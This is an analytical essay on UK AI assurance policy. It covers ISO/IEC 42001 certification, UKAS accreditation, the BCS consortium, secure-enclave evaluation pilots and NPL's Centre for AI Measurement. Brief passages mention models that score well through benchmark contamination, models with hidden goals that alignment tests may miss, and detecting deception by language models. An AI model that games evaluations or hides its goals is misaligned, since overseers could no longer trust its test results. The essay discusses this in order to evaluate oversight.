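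Waiting for good standards also has drawbacks, though adopting bad ones can be worse. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure to use, which compares groups' selection rates as a ratio, like the four-fifths rule. Several interviewees thought this ratio was a poor proxy for risk. One pointed out that it ignores accuracy, so a tool that selected people at random could do well on it. Some interviewees still valued the law for making audits normal, while others feared that weak standards would make assurance merely symbolic and discredit the profession.

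Individuals can be certified before the standards are complete, provided that the certificate is narrow. A credential for auditing governance or testing predictive systems for bias could be useful evidence of competence fairly soon, but one for AI assurance in general would mainly show that its holder had taken a course. The government plans to produce the skills framework first and certification afterwards, which allows for narrow certificates, though the roadmap does not guarantee them.

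### How the industry received it

BCS was delighted with the roadmap, saying that it reflected long-standing recommendations from its members and included its own proposals throughout. The government had cited BCS's call for a register of AI assurance professionals as evidence of growing demand for professionalisation. But BCS is a professional body and later won the leading role in the consortium, so its enthusiasm is little evidence that the government chose the right option. This pattern is common in the field. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify assurers, many interviewees nominated their own organisations.

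Somebody has to run a professional scheme, and BCS is an obvious candidate because it is an established body with experience of certifying people. The usual protection against a certifier's self-interest is a trusted authority above it. Most of the interviewees wanted government or national accreditation to provide this, and one proposed UKAS.

In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which she said matched the principles in ICAEW's own code. She added that practitioners can already apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, to AI, but thought it debatable whether this was enough.

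Mallowah's point weakens the claim that AI assurance lacks standards. ISAE 3000 covers how to plan an engagement, gather evidence and report a conclusion, and accountants have long applied it to subjects other than company accounts. But it cannot supply the criteria for judging an AI system.

In *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), techUK, the technology industry's trade association, also supports the decision to build on existing expertise. It asks for consistency with international standards, enough flexibility for different uses of AI, and an assurance industry that is "commercially viable". A profession helps make the industry viable only if a credential brings in more through higher fees and extra clients than it costs to obtain, which depends on how many companies want assurance.

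### Nobody has to buy assurance

*Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a newsletter essay by wildandempty, criticises the roadmap for doing too little to create demand for audits. The government neither made audits mandatory nor set capability or risk thresholds that would trigger one. Careless companies can therefore skip assurance and still benefit from any public trust that more careful competitors build by paying for it. wildandempty also wanted a standard report template, because buyers cannot compare audits that measure different things and report them in different ways. The essay still calls the roadmap a "sensible first step".

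Practitioners had similar doubts. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability, and two thought the market was healthiest in industries that are already heavily regulated. One of these named banking, healthcare and manufacturing. The researchers also cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. If so, a policy that improves supply could produce well-qualified assurers with too few clients.

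The UK Cyber Security Council is a good model for organising a profession, but it offers no solution to the weaker demand for AI assurance. A company that neglects its cyber security may lose its own data and money, so it has a selfish reason to hire a professional. When recruitment software is biased, applicants bear most of the loss, and the employer may never find out.

The best reply on the government's behalf is that it was right to develop the profession before requiring companies to buy audits. If ministers had made audits compulsory in 2025, companies would have had to buy them when nobody could judge their quality. New York's experience suggests that many would have bought the cheapest audit that satisfied the rule. Compulsion can also favour large suppliers. One interviewee thought that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of big online platforms, had in effect given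 that market to the four largest accountancy firms because its requirements were so demanding.

That is a good argument against an immediate mandate but a much weaker one against announcing a future mandate. Another interviewee proposed compulsory annual audits from 2027, to give the industry a couple of years to prepare. The roadmap contains no date for a mandate, although setting one in law would have given universities, training companies and assurance firms reason to expect their investment to pay off.

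Supporters of a voluntary approach can point to car seat belts, which Groves and colleagues discuss at length. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point belt in 1959, the company gave up its patent rights and published evidence that the belt worked, and other manufacturers adopted it before the law required them to. But critics can cite the same history, because British law made manufacturers fit belts from 1965 and made drivers wear them only from 1983, 24 years after the invention. Volvo could also show from crash tests that its belt protected people, whereas there is still little evidence that AI assurance prevents harm.

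Demand could also come from customers, without any general law. Most organisations buy their AI from suppliers and can make independent checks a condition of the contract. An interviewee from a multinational consultancy described asking a supplier to go through certification. The supplier found it very demanding but afterwards won work with the consultancy's competitors too. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported that procurement teams were beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. However, techUK is a trade association whose members sell assurance, so it has reason to be optimistic, and a policy document may be enough to satisfy a contract that requires good governance, without an outside test.

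The state is the largest customer. In January 2025 Clifford urged the government to use its buying power to shape the AI market, and to write quality standards and performance evaluations into its contracts. Requiring independent assurance in high-risk public contracts would have created demand without a new law and let the government find out which assurers were good, but it made no such commitment in September.

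## UKAS accreditation and what an AI management certificate shows

When the government put off accrediting assurance firms in September 2025, UKAS had already spent a year and a half on a narrower project to accredit the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. That project has since finished, and a company can now pay an accredited body to audit how it manages AI. No other part of the UK's third-party system has progressed as far.

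### How UKAS assesses a certification body

UKAS judges applicants against international standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, whether for food safety or for AI, and covers competence, impartiality and consistency. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses the same two standards, and its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces much of their text.

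The assessors look at the certification body's procedures and its staff's qualifications. They also accompany its auditors on real audits, which UKAS calls witnessing. Witnessing matters because a certification body with excellent manuals can still have poor auditors. In September 2025 UKAS was witnessing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. A company that wants a certificate has to let the assessors observe its audit.

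A successful applicant gets a public schedule that lists what it may certify under its accreditation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the certification company NQA has 34 pages, one of which concerns AI. It lists 38 sectors, from fishing to education, in which NQA may certify clients to ISO 9001, the quality management standard. For AI it lists only four roles a client might have: developer, producer, provider and user. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI lists the same four.

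Neither schedule lists an industry or a type of AI, so a buyer cannot tell from either one whether the body has ever audited a company that makes language models. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to understand the client's technology, and UKAS presumably checks this, but the public record does not show it.

### The pilot, from 2024 to 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023. UKAS then invited certification bodies to say by the end of March 2024 whether they wanted to certify against it. Six had applied by July, according to *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from the British Measurement and Testing Association. UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* gives a total of eight. UKAS also had to decide what its assessors needed to know, and it consulted accreditation bodies in other countries so that their approaches would match.

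UKAS issued a second call in May 2025. By September, seven bodies were close to accreditation (ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK) and another 12 had applications in progress. Most of the seven are general certification companies. NQA, for example, also certifies systems for food safety, energy management and bribery prevention.

BSI was the first to gain accreditation, which BSI (2025) announced on 17 November, 23 months after the standard appeared. This was slow for the AI industry, but for most of that time UKAS had no final version of ISO/IEC 42006 to work with. The catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) gives its release date as 7 July 2025.

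At least four more of the seven have since been accredited. TÜV NORD, the German group that includes TUV UK, received its UKAS accreditation at a ceremony on 30 January 2026. Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported ISOQAR's in March. LRQA has announced its own, and NQA's appears in the schedule of 30 October. UKAS says in *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* that the pilot is over and that its ordinary operations team now handles applications.

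An accredited certificate can come through bodies other than UKAS. BSI also holds Dutch accreditation for the same standard, and it added American accreditation in March (BSI, 2026).

There is no reliable public count of certificates. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to confirm the status of a particular company's certificate to anyone who asks, which lets a buyer check a supplier easily. But the body need not publish a list, so a researcher who wants a national total would have to collect figures from many bodies that work across borders.

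In August 2026 UKAS extended its AI work from organisations to people by accrediting two personal certificates from PECB (2026), a company that trains and certifies professionals. One is for people who set up AI management systems and the other is for people who lead audits of them. This partly fills the gap in accredited personal certificates that the government identified in 2025. But PECB's announcement misleadingly describes the holders as people "implementing and auditing AI systems". Both certificates concern ISO/IEC 42001, so they are evidence that someone can audit a company's procedures, not that they can test a model.

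### What a company must do under ISO/IEC 42001

The standard is open to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. It has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company already certified to either can extend its existing arrangements.

Managers first decide which activities the management system will cover. They write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. They then assess the risks of the company's AI, choose how to treat each one, and separately assess how the AI could affect individuals, groups and society. Staff need suitable training, and the company has to keep records. Once the system is running, the company monitors it, audits it internally, has senior managers review the results, corrects whatever has gone wrong, and repeats the cycle.

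An annex to the standard lists possible safeguards, called controls. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover areas such as data, transparency, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. The company records which controls it has adopted in a document called a statement of applicability.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) states in its introduction that it avoids "specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can match the level of control to the risk. This flexibility lets one standard serve both a hospital and a software start-up, but it also means that the standard contains no maximum error rate and no definition of unfair bias. The company sets its own objectives, and the auditor checks whether it has a working system for meeting them.

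### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for the auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from offering management system consultancy to any company, including those they don't certify. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars them from advising their AI certification clients on managing information security, data protection or risk, and from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI products. An assurance firm that helps companies set up management systems would have to give up that business before it could certify anyone. This may be one reason general certification companies dominated the pilot.

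NABCB's checklist also requires an auditor to have a university-level education, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and some supervised audits. A year of AI experience is enough to follow a developer's explanation of a bias test, but probably not to notice a subtle flaw in it. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology, but members can divide that expertise between them. This is close to what the practitioners in *Going pro?* wanted.

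Audit team leaders normally need experience of three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. During a transition period that can last until 2027, three information security audits count instead. UKAS could hardly have started without this concession, because nobody had yet audited against the new standard. But some early certificates will be based on audits led by people who were new to auditing AI.

Auditors also have some power over what they can access. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the body cannot audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead.

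Auditors set the length of an audit by starting from the number of people who work on the client's AI and then adjusting for other factors, according to the contents list of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). Headcount is a sensible measure of how much management there is to inspect, but a poor guide to how powerful the models are, because a small team can build or deploy a very capable one.

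### A hiring tool goes through the process

Suppose a 40-person company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a large employer will not buy it without an accredited certificate.

The company starts by building its management system. It writes a policy, puts its head of product in charge of the tool and lists the risks, including the risk that the tool favours men. As one of its controls, it decides to run a bias test on every new version. It then audits itself, and its directors review the results. A guide by the audit firm Sensiba, *ISO/IEC 42001*, allows four months for this stage.

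Next, the company applies to a certification body and proposes a scope, such as the development and sale of the ranking tool. It has to disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, who. The certification body checks whether it has auditors who know enough about recruitment and this kind of AI, and should turn the work down if it does not.

Stage 1 of the audit is mainly a document review. The auditor reads the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. The auditor might point out, for example, that the impact assessment barely mentions disabled applicants, which gives the company a chance to deal with the problem before it becomes a formal finding.

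In stage 2 the auditor checks whether staff follow the company's own rules by interviewing people, watching them work and sampling records. The company released six versions of the tool in the past year, and the auditor asks for the bias test results for three of them. The company has no results for one of the three. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a specific requirement. The auditor records the requirement and the evidence but may not suggest a cause or a remedy, because that would count as consultancy.

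The company discovers that an engineer rushed out an urgent fix and skipped the test. It tests that version and changes its release software to block any version without a test result. For a minor nonconformity like this one, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. For a major one, such as never having run a bias test, the certification body would need proof that the correction had worked. If it could not verify this within six months, it would have to repeat stage 2.

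Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in the first two years and a full audit in the third. On Sensiba's timetable, the company gets its certificate about eight months after starting the process.

In this example nobody outside the company tested the tool. The auditor confirmed that bias tests took place and that the company acted when one was missing. The audit could go somewhat deeper, because the auditor has to check that the company has identified the controls it needs for its risks. The auditor should question a bias test that ignored disability. But if the company had tested for disability bias with a bad method and wrongly concluded that there was none, an auditor working from interviews and records could easily miss the mistake.

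### What a buyer may infer from the certificate

The table sets out what the large employer in the example can reasonably conclude.

| The employer may infer that | The employer may not infer that |
|---|---|
| The company has an AI policy, named people in charge and a process for assessing risks | The tool is accurate, safe or fair |
| An independent auditor sampled the records and found the process in use | The auditor tested the tool or saw every record |
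| The company corrected any major nonconformities and had an accepted plan for minor ones | No problems remain |
| The certificate covers the activities in its stated scope | It covers all the company's AI |
| An auditor will return within a year | Someone will check each new version before its release |
| UKAS found the certification body competent and impartial | UKAS examined the company |
| The company has a system for keeping track of its legal duties | The company complies with the law |

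*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that a certificate is evidence that a process for dealing with AI risks has been audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The book adds that the certification bodies' own standard says so, which is a slight exaggeration. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, a certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Neither rule mentions safety or fairness, though the ban on product labels clearly supports the same conclusion. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical machinery such as robotaxis, also distinguishes conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 from evaluation of the AI itself.

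*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act, which treats recruitment software as high-risk. The standard is not harmonised, so British exporters that meet it are not presumed to comply with EU law.

The gap between audits is another weakness. Certified companies must promptly report changes that could affect their management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a new owner, new senior staff and major changes to procedures, but not a new AI model. The hiring company could replace its model the week after an audit and keep the certificate, as long as it followed its own rules for doing so.

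The certificate still has some value. A company that has to keep test records and show them to an outside auditor every year is less likely to stop testing, and the employer now knows that those records exist. It should ask to see them, especially the results and method of the latest bias test, which would be much better evidence about the tool than the certificate. Accredited certification is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies' AI does less harm.

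### Accreditation for testing the AI itself

In the roadmap, the UK government expected accreditation to have little effect on quality in the near term because the standards behind it were "limited in number and scope". It cited the UKAS pilot as a promising but narrow effort. The pilot's results support this assessment, as UKAS accreditation for organisations that check AI is still based on one management standard.

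UKAS already accredits testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 and inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020 to examine products in other fields. A laboratory could feed the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and report how far the scores diverge. An inspector could examine the tool and decide whether it meets set requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. Either would give the employer direct evidence of how the tool behaves.

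UKAS does not appear to have accredited anyone to do this for AI systems, or announced a plan to. The project on its AI page concerns the certification of management systems. UKAS's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in Accredited Conformity Assessment* (2025) covers the use of AI by laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in their own work, not the assessment of AI systems. They should, for example, make someone responsible for deciding that an AI tool is fit for purpose. BSI sells tests of algorithms and datasets, but the government did not describe that service as accredited.

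A shortage of standards is only part of the explanation, because ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories use their own methods if they validate them. Laboratories could also build on existing material. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a step-by-step assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, that covers fairness, reliability, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and human control. UKAS could probably accredit a laboratory for a well-defined bias test of hiring software within a few years if one applied. But laboratories have little reason to apply while so few customers ask for accredited tests.

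Agreed measurements would make validation easier. BMTA reported in February 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The centre may eventually supply some of these measurements. General-purpose models will be harder to test than hiring software, because the same question can produce different answers and a result applies only to the version tested.

Alignment tests are the hardest to validate. A laboratory can check a bias test by running it on software with a known bias, but to check an alignment test this way, it would need models whose real goals it already knew. Researchers can train models with deliberate flaws for this purpose, but a test that detects those flaws may miss ones that arise by accident.

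## Access to AI systems and the £11 million fund for new methods

A laboratory with a good test still needs the developer's cooperation to run it. The government's 2025 roadmap listed poor access to AI systems and a shortage of new testing methods among four barriers. In response, the government promised to find out what access assurers need from their clients and to set up an £11 million fund for new methods. These measures are more relevant to frontier models than its plan for a profession.

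### What an assurer needs to see

The UK government lists five kinds of information that an assurer may need. The table applies them to the company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

| Kind of information | Example from the hiring tool | What an assurer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that set the limits of the system's functions and use | A specification that the tool ranks applicants for office jobs | Check whether customers also use it for other jobs |
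| Inputs and outputs | The applications used in training, and the scores the tool gives | Compare the scores of men and women |
| The algorithm and its parameters | The code, and the numbers the model learned in training | Trace which parts of an application raise or lower a score |
| Oversight and change management | Monitoring reports and a log of new versions | Check whether anyone tested an urgent fix |
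| Documents on management and governance | The AI policy and the risk assessment | Audit the company against ISO/IEC 42001 |

Few assurance services need full access to an AI system. The government describes a range from "minimal access", which means reading the relevant documents, to "white box" access, which means examining the system's inner workings. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can do most of the job with documents and interviews. An assurer testing an application-scoring tool for bias has to submit applications and read the scores, but does not need to see any code. White-box access helps an assurer find out why the tool gives those scores, and an alignment assessment of a frontier model may need it too.

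Some companies refuse assurers access to protect commercial secrets, such as their training data. Others refuse because they put product deadlines first or do not realise that their systems carry risks. A company that does not know what the assurer needs can also hand over too much, which may expose personal data or weaken its security. Some companies never kept good records and have little to share.

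The government suggested three remedies: secure technical environments in which an assurer can examine a system, which help companies that worry about secrets; guidelines on what clients should share, for those that don't know; and transparency standards. The standards are a weaker remedy than the government implies. It wrote that one, IEEE 7001, "requires" government-funded AI systems to be transparent, but IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

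None of this will do much to persuade a company with other priorities to grant access. Certification bodies have more leverage because they must refuse to audit a client that withholds essential material, but this works only on companies that want a certificate.

Access is harder still when the client does not have the information. If the hiring company built its tool on a language model rented from an American developer, it can show an assurer its instructions to the model and the scores it returns, but not the model's parameters or training data. The government acknowledged that assurance firms often lack insight into how developers build AI. It treated this as a reason to fund research, and did not propose requiring developers to give assurers access.

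### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

The government's example of a secure environment was a pilot by AISI, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. The pilot addressed risks to both sides of a frontier evaluation. Someone may steal or copy the model, a very valuable product, if the developer sends it to the evaluator. If the evaluator instead sends its questions to the developer, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then score well because it was trained on the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark contamination.

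A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that can hold both secrets, the model and the questions. Both arrive encrypted, and the computer's owner cannot read them while the enclave is working on them. The two sides also need to know which program is running inside, since a malicious one could copy the model. They check this through a process called attestation. The hardware uses a built-in secret key to sign a record of the software it has loaded, from the start-up code to the application. An outside service verifies the signature, and each side checks that the record matches the software it agreed to. If someone has altered the program, the record will not match, and neither side has to release its secrets.

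*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the pilot worked. Anthropic and AISI each set up a server that held its confidential material and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on what could go into the enclave and who could see the results. The model and the questions were sent to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud only after staff at both organisations had read and approved the code. The enclave ran the evaluation, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, leaving nothing on the machine.

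The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The transfer and the computing took 71 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues consider this the main finding. They think engineers could easily shorten the computing, but reducing the negotiation will take research.

But the pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential questions. It therefore showed that two organisations could agree on an evaluation and run it, but it did not show that a developer would trust an enclave with a model worth billions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed "the central milestone" of protecting assets that were actually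 confidential.

The researcher could also see the whole architecture of GPT-2, which a developer would want to hide in a commercial model. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and an attacker might learn something about the model from the timing of messages between the chips. Trask and colleagues left both problems to later research. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure site.

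OpenMined reported in August 2026 that it had reached the milestone with a different group of partners. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose parameters are secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own questions. Neither evaluator could see the parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. This is much better evidence that enclaves can work than the 2024 pilot was, although Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model from 2025 and well behind the frontier by then. Google DeepMind did not name AISI among the partners.

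Enclaves suit some kinds of assurance better than others. Half an hour of negotiation is reasonable for running a fixed set of questions once, but it is a serious obstacle for an investigator who notices something odd and wants to try 20 follow-up experiments, if both sides have to approve each new program. Enclaves also protect confidentiality without deepening access, so an evaluator who can only send questions and read answers learns no more about the model's inner workings inside an enclave than outside one. Most British assurance firms have clients like the hiring company, for which a confidentiality agreement is probably enough.

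### The mapping of access requirements

The government gave the BCS-led consortium the job of finding out what assurers need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes this job as mapping the requirements for each type of assurance, identifying the barriers to access, and informing guidelines for firms that commission assurance. The consortium is due to deliver a document on information access requirements by the end of its first year, in June 2027.

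The consortium does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on 28 September, described the mapping as still under way and listed a session on the remaining "sticking points". Most of the delay came at the start, because the government took nine months after publishing the roadmap to launch the consortium.

A good map would still be useful. An assurance firm that asks the hiring company for six months of scores could cite a government-backed document that lists such data as normal for a bias audit, and the company could cite the same document to refuse a request for its entire customer database. Guidelines for firms that commission assurance will not help much when an outside developer holds the information, unless they also include advice for buyers to secure access in their contracts. The government has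 said only that it will "explore levers" for putting the guidelines into practice.

### A fund with two descriptions

The government justified the AI Assurance Innovation Fund by saying that AI that matches or exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks "looks increasingly likely to emerge in the near future" and would bring new risks. It added that the market gave assurance firms little incentive to invest in new methods. The £11 million would support new ways to identify and address the risks of "high-capability AI systems", a term the government did not define.

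On the web page that accompanied the roadmap, however, the UK government described the fund as "focused on the 8 industrial strategy sectors". These are advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a bank or a drug company may well use a highly capable model, but they favour different projects. A new way to detect deception by language models would fit the first description, though its developers might struggle to say which sector it served. Work on checking a factory's fault detector would fit the second, even if the detector was a simple model. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, combines the two by describing the fund as support for "scalable and adaptive solutions"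 for highly capable systems, with a focus on the eight sectors. The choice between such projects would depend on the selection criteria, which the government does not appear to have published.

The government promised to open the first round for applications in spring 2026 but probably missed that date. In its entry updated on 28 July, the OECD still wrote that the fund "will issue" £11 million, and it listed no awards. Two months later, techUK's conference programme included the question of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". There is no sign of a call for applications or an award by early December.

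### Where the money seems to have gone

Most of the £11 million may already be committed to the Centre for AI Measurement, which the government announced in January 2026 and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) will lead. NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the Innovation Fund and said it would deliver on the fund's objectives. According to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and £12.6 million with it.

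If the fund pays for the centre's contract, the contract takes up 95% of it and leaves £500,000 for everyone else. With VAT, the contract costs more than the whole fund. The government has not explained how the two sums relate, and it may have found separate money for the centre. In November, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri still described the £11 million fund as a current initiative in their essay *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). But the similar amounts and NPL's description suggest that the centre has largely replaced the open competition that the government seemed to promise. The two could also overlap if the centre passes some of its money on to other organisations. NPL's launch programme, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, mentions "future funding and support opportunities" for them.

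A single centre has advantages over a competition. It can maintain tests for years, whereas a grant-funded team often moves on when the money runs out, and a measurement method is more useful if everyone adopts it. The drawback is that the government is relying on one institution in a field where nobody knows which methods will work. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying that only one supplier could do the work for technical reasons. This is plausible for measurement, since NPL is the national measurement institute, but less obviously true of another task in the contract, helping companies develop new assurance products.

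DSIT's earlier grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, awarded over £500,000 to four teams in 2024, roughly £125,000 each, to develop new ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. DSIT encouraged the teams to work with regulators and to consider what fairness means in each setting as well as how to calculate it. The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are publicly available. Its subject was narrow, but applicants knew what problem to solve. The Innovation Fund had over 20 times as much money and a much vaguer aim.

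In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed body, launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations that use generative AI, aiming to turn what they learn into common practice for technical testing. Pairing addresses both access and demand, because each tester gets a real system to work on and a partner that has agreed to the test. However, the tests cover the partners' applications and not the underlying models, which limits the pilot's relevance to frontier models. The UK government cited the pilot as an example of what other countries were funding, but did not propose a similar scheme.

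### The Centre for AI Measurement

NPL's contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth about £2.6 million a year. The centre is to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, support companies that develop assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. Under the contract, the research is to have "a focus on highly capable AI systems", so the wording, at least, keeps the fund's original aim.

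The centre's contribution is metrology, the science of measurement. Suppose an assurer gives the hiring tool 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and it passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The gap is five percentage points, but with samples of this size the margin of error is about six points either way. A second assurer using different applications could find no gap, or a ten-point gap, even if neither assurer made a mistake. If neither states the margin, a buyer will think one of them is incompetent. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) adds that a buyer also needs to know the conditions of a test and how far its results apply elsewhere, since the same system may behave differently with other data or less human supervision.

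This kind of work would benefit the whole market, but private firms have little reason to pay for it because their competitors could use the results for free. It is most useful where people already agree on what to measure. For example, one NPL scientist tests police facial recognition for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, where a match is either right or wrong. There is no such agreement on what to measure when assessing a model's goals, and better estimates of uncertainty will not settle that question.

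The centre has started slowly. In September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. The call closed on 9 October, and NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November. Crick notes that the questionnaire had no separate category for the creative industries, one of the eight sectors the fund is supposed to serve, so respondents from film or publishing had to choose "Other".

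The performance targets are also modest. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year and take part in at least three collaborative projects or industry events. It could meet these targets without producing a test that any assurance firm uses. Targets in research contracts are often easy to meet, so these are weak evidence of how ambitious NPL is, but they leave the government with little leverage under the contract if the work moves away from highly capable systems.

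AISI's role in the centre is unclear, and no published document defines it. techUK wrote in June 2026 that NPL and AISI "anchor the innovation and measurement work", but the contract names NPL as the only supplier, and NPL's announcement of the centre does not mention AISI. The clearest public link between the two bodies is the launch programme, which lists AISI's deputy director for strategy and international work as one of four speakers on a panel about measurement. They may well also cooperate informally.

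That is a missed opportunity, because AISI has years of experience in testing frontier models and software for doing it, both of which the centre lacks. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, is open source, and several other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect could become the industry standard, which would spare new assurance firms the cost of building their own tools. They also want AISI to help companies become trusted providers, but acknowledge that this would go beyond its remit as a security research body and that widening the remit would require a political decision.

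Sharing software would be easier than getting access to models. AISI tests unreleased models with developers' voluntary agreement and has no legal power to require access. It could teach a private firm to run its evaluations, but the firm would still have to persuade the developer to give it access.

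## June 2026: the consortium, its code of ethics and its skills framework

The consortium that is mapping what assurers need from their clients also has the larger job of working out what AI assurance professionals should know and how they should behave. The government launched it in the second week of June 2026, around the time of an AI Adoption Summit at which it announced £200 million to help businesses take up AI. Over an initial period of one year, the consortium will write documents for the people who assess AI systems. Its published tasks do not include assessing any systems itself, although Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* describes it as aiming to measure and evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems.

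### The members

Emma McGuigan, a technologist, chairs the consortium, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. BCS lists six founding organisations: itself, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), a professional body for people who manage quality in organisations. The consortium also includes two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at the University of Southampton.

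This is roughly the membership the government asked for in its roadmap, drawn from the national quality infrastructure and existing professional bodies. All four people on the list, including both independent experts, are members or fellows of BCS. Many senior people in British computing are too, so this is weak evidence of whose side they would take in a dispute. But "independent" here seems to mean only that the experts do not represent a member organisation.

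The core list contains no company that specialises in AI assurance. BSI comes closest, since it sells algorithm tests and management system certificates. The list also has no regulator and no large buyer of assurance. ICAEW, which CDEI named in 2021 as a partner for exploring an AI assurance profession, is missing, and so are AISI and the specialist organisations that evaluate frontier models. Some of these may be among the consortium's "range of Observers", whom BCS does not name.

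Companies take part through an Industry Advisory Group led by techUK, which wants the group to include firms that build, buy and deploy AI. The companies' interests sometimes conflict. For example, a specialist assurer would like rules that entitle it to see a client's data, which many clients would not want. BCS does not list the group's members, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence small assurance firms have in it compared with large developers.

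### Five workstreams

The consortium has divided its work into five workstreams, each with something to deliver by June 2027.

| Workstream | Task | Due in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | Define what people need to know and be able to do to practise AI assurance | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Write a voluntary, government-backed code and decide how people demonstrate that they follow it | The code and a process for registration |
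| Information access | Map what assurers need to see | Requirements on information access |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Examine the data standards behind assurance and compare the UK's approach with those of the EU and the US | Recommendations on adopting data standards and on making the skills framework work abroad |
| Building the profession | Consider how the profession should grow and whether it should use certification or registration | A vision paper and recommendations |

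The government's roadmap left registration until after the first year, but BCS's outline brings the process for registration forward into that year. It is unclear how firm this is, because the statement BCS issued at the launch mentions a code but no register.

It makes sense to develop the code and the register together, because clients need a public list of signatories to check whether a particular auditor has to follow the code. But the timetable is awkward, because one workstream will already have designed a register by the time another has considered whether the profession should use certification or registration. The skills framework also has to be nearly complete before the admission rules can be finished, since assessors need a standard to judge applicants against, yet all of this work is due at the same time.

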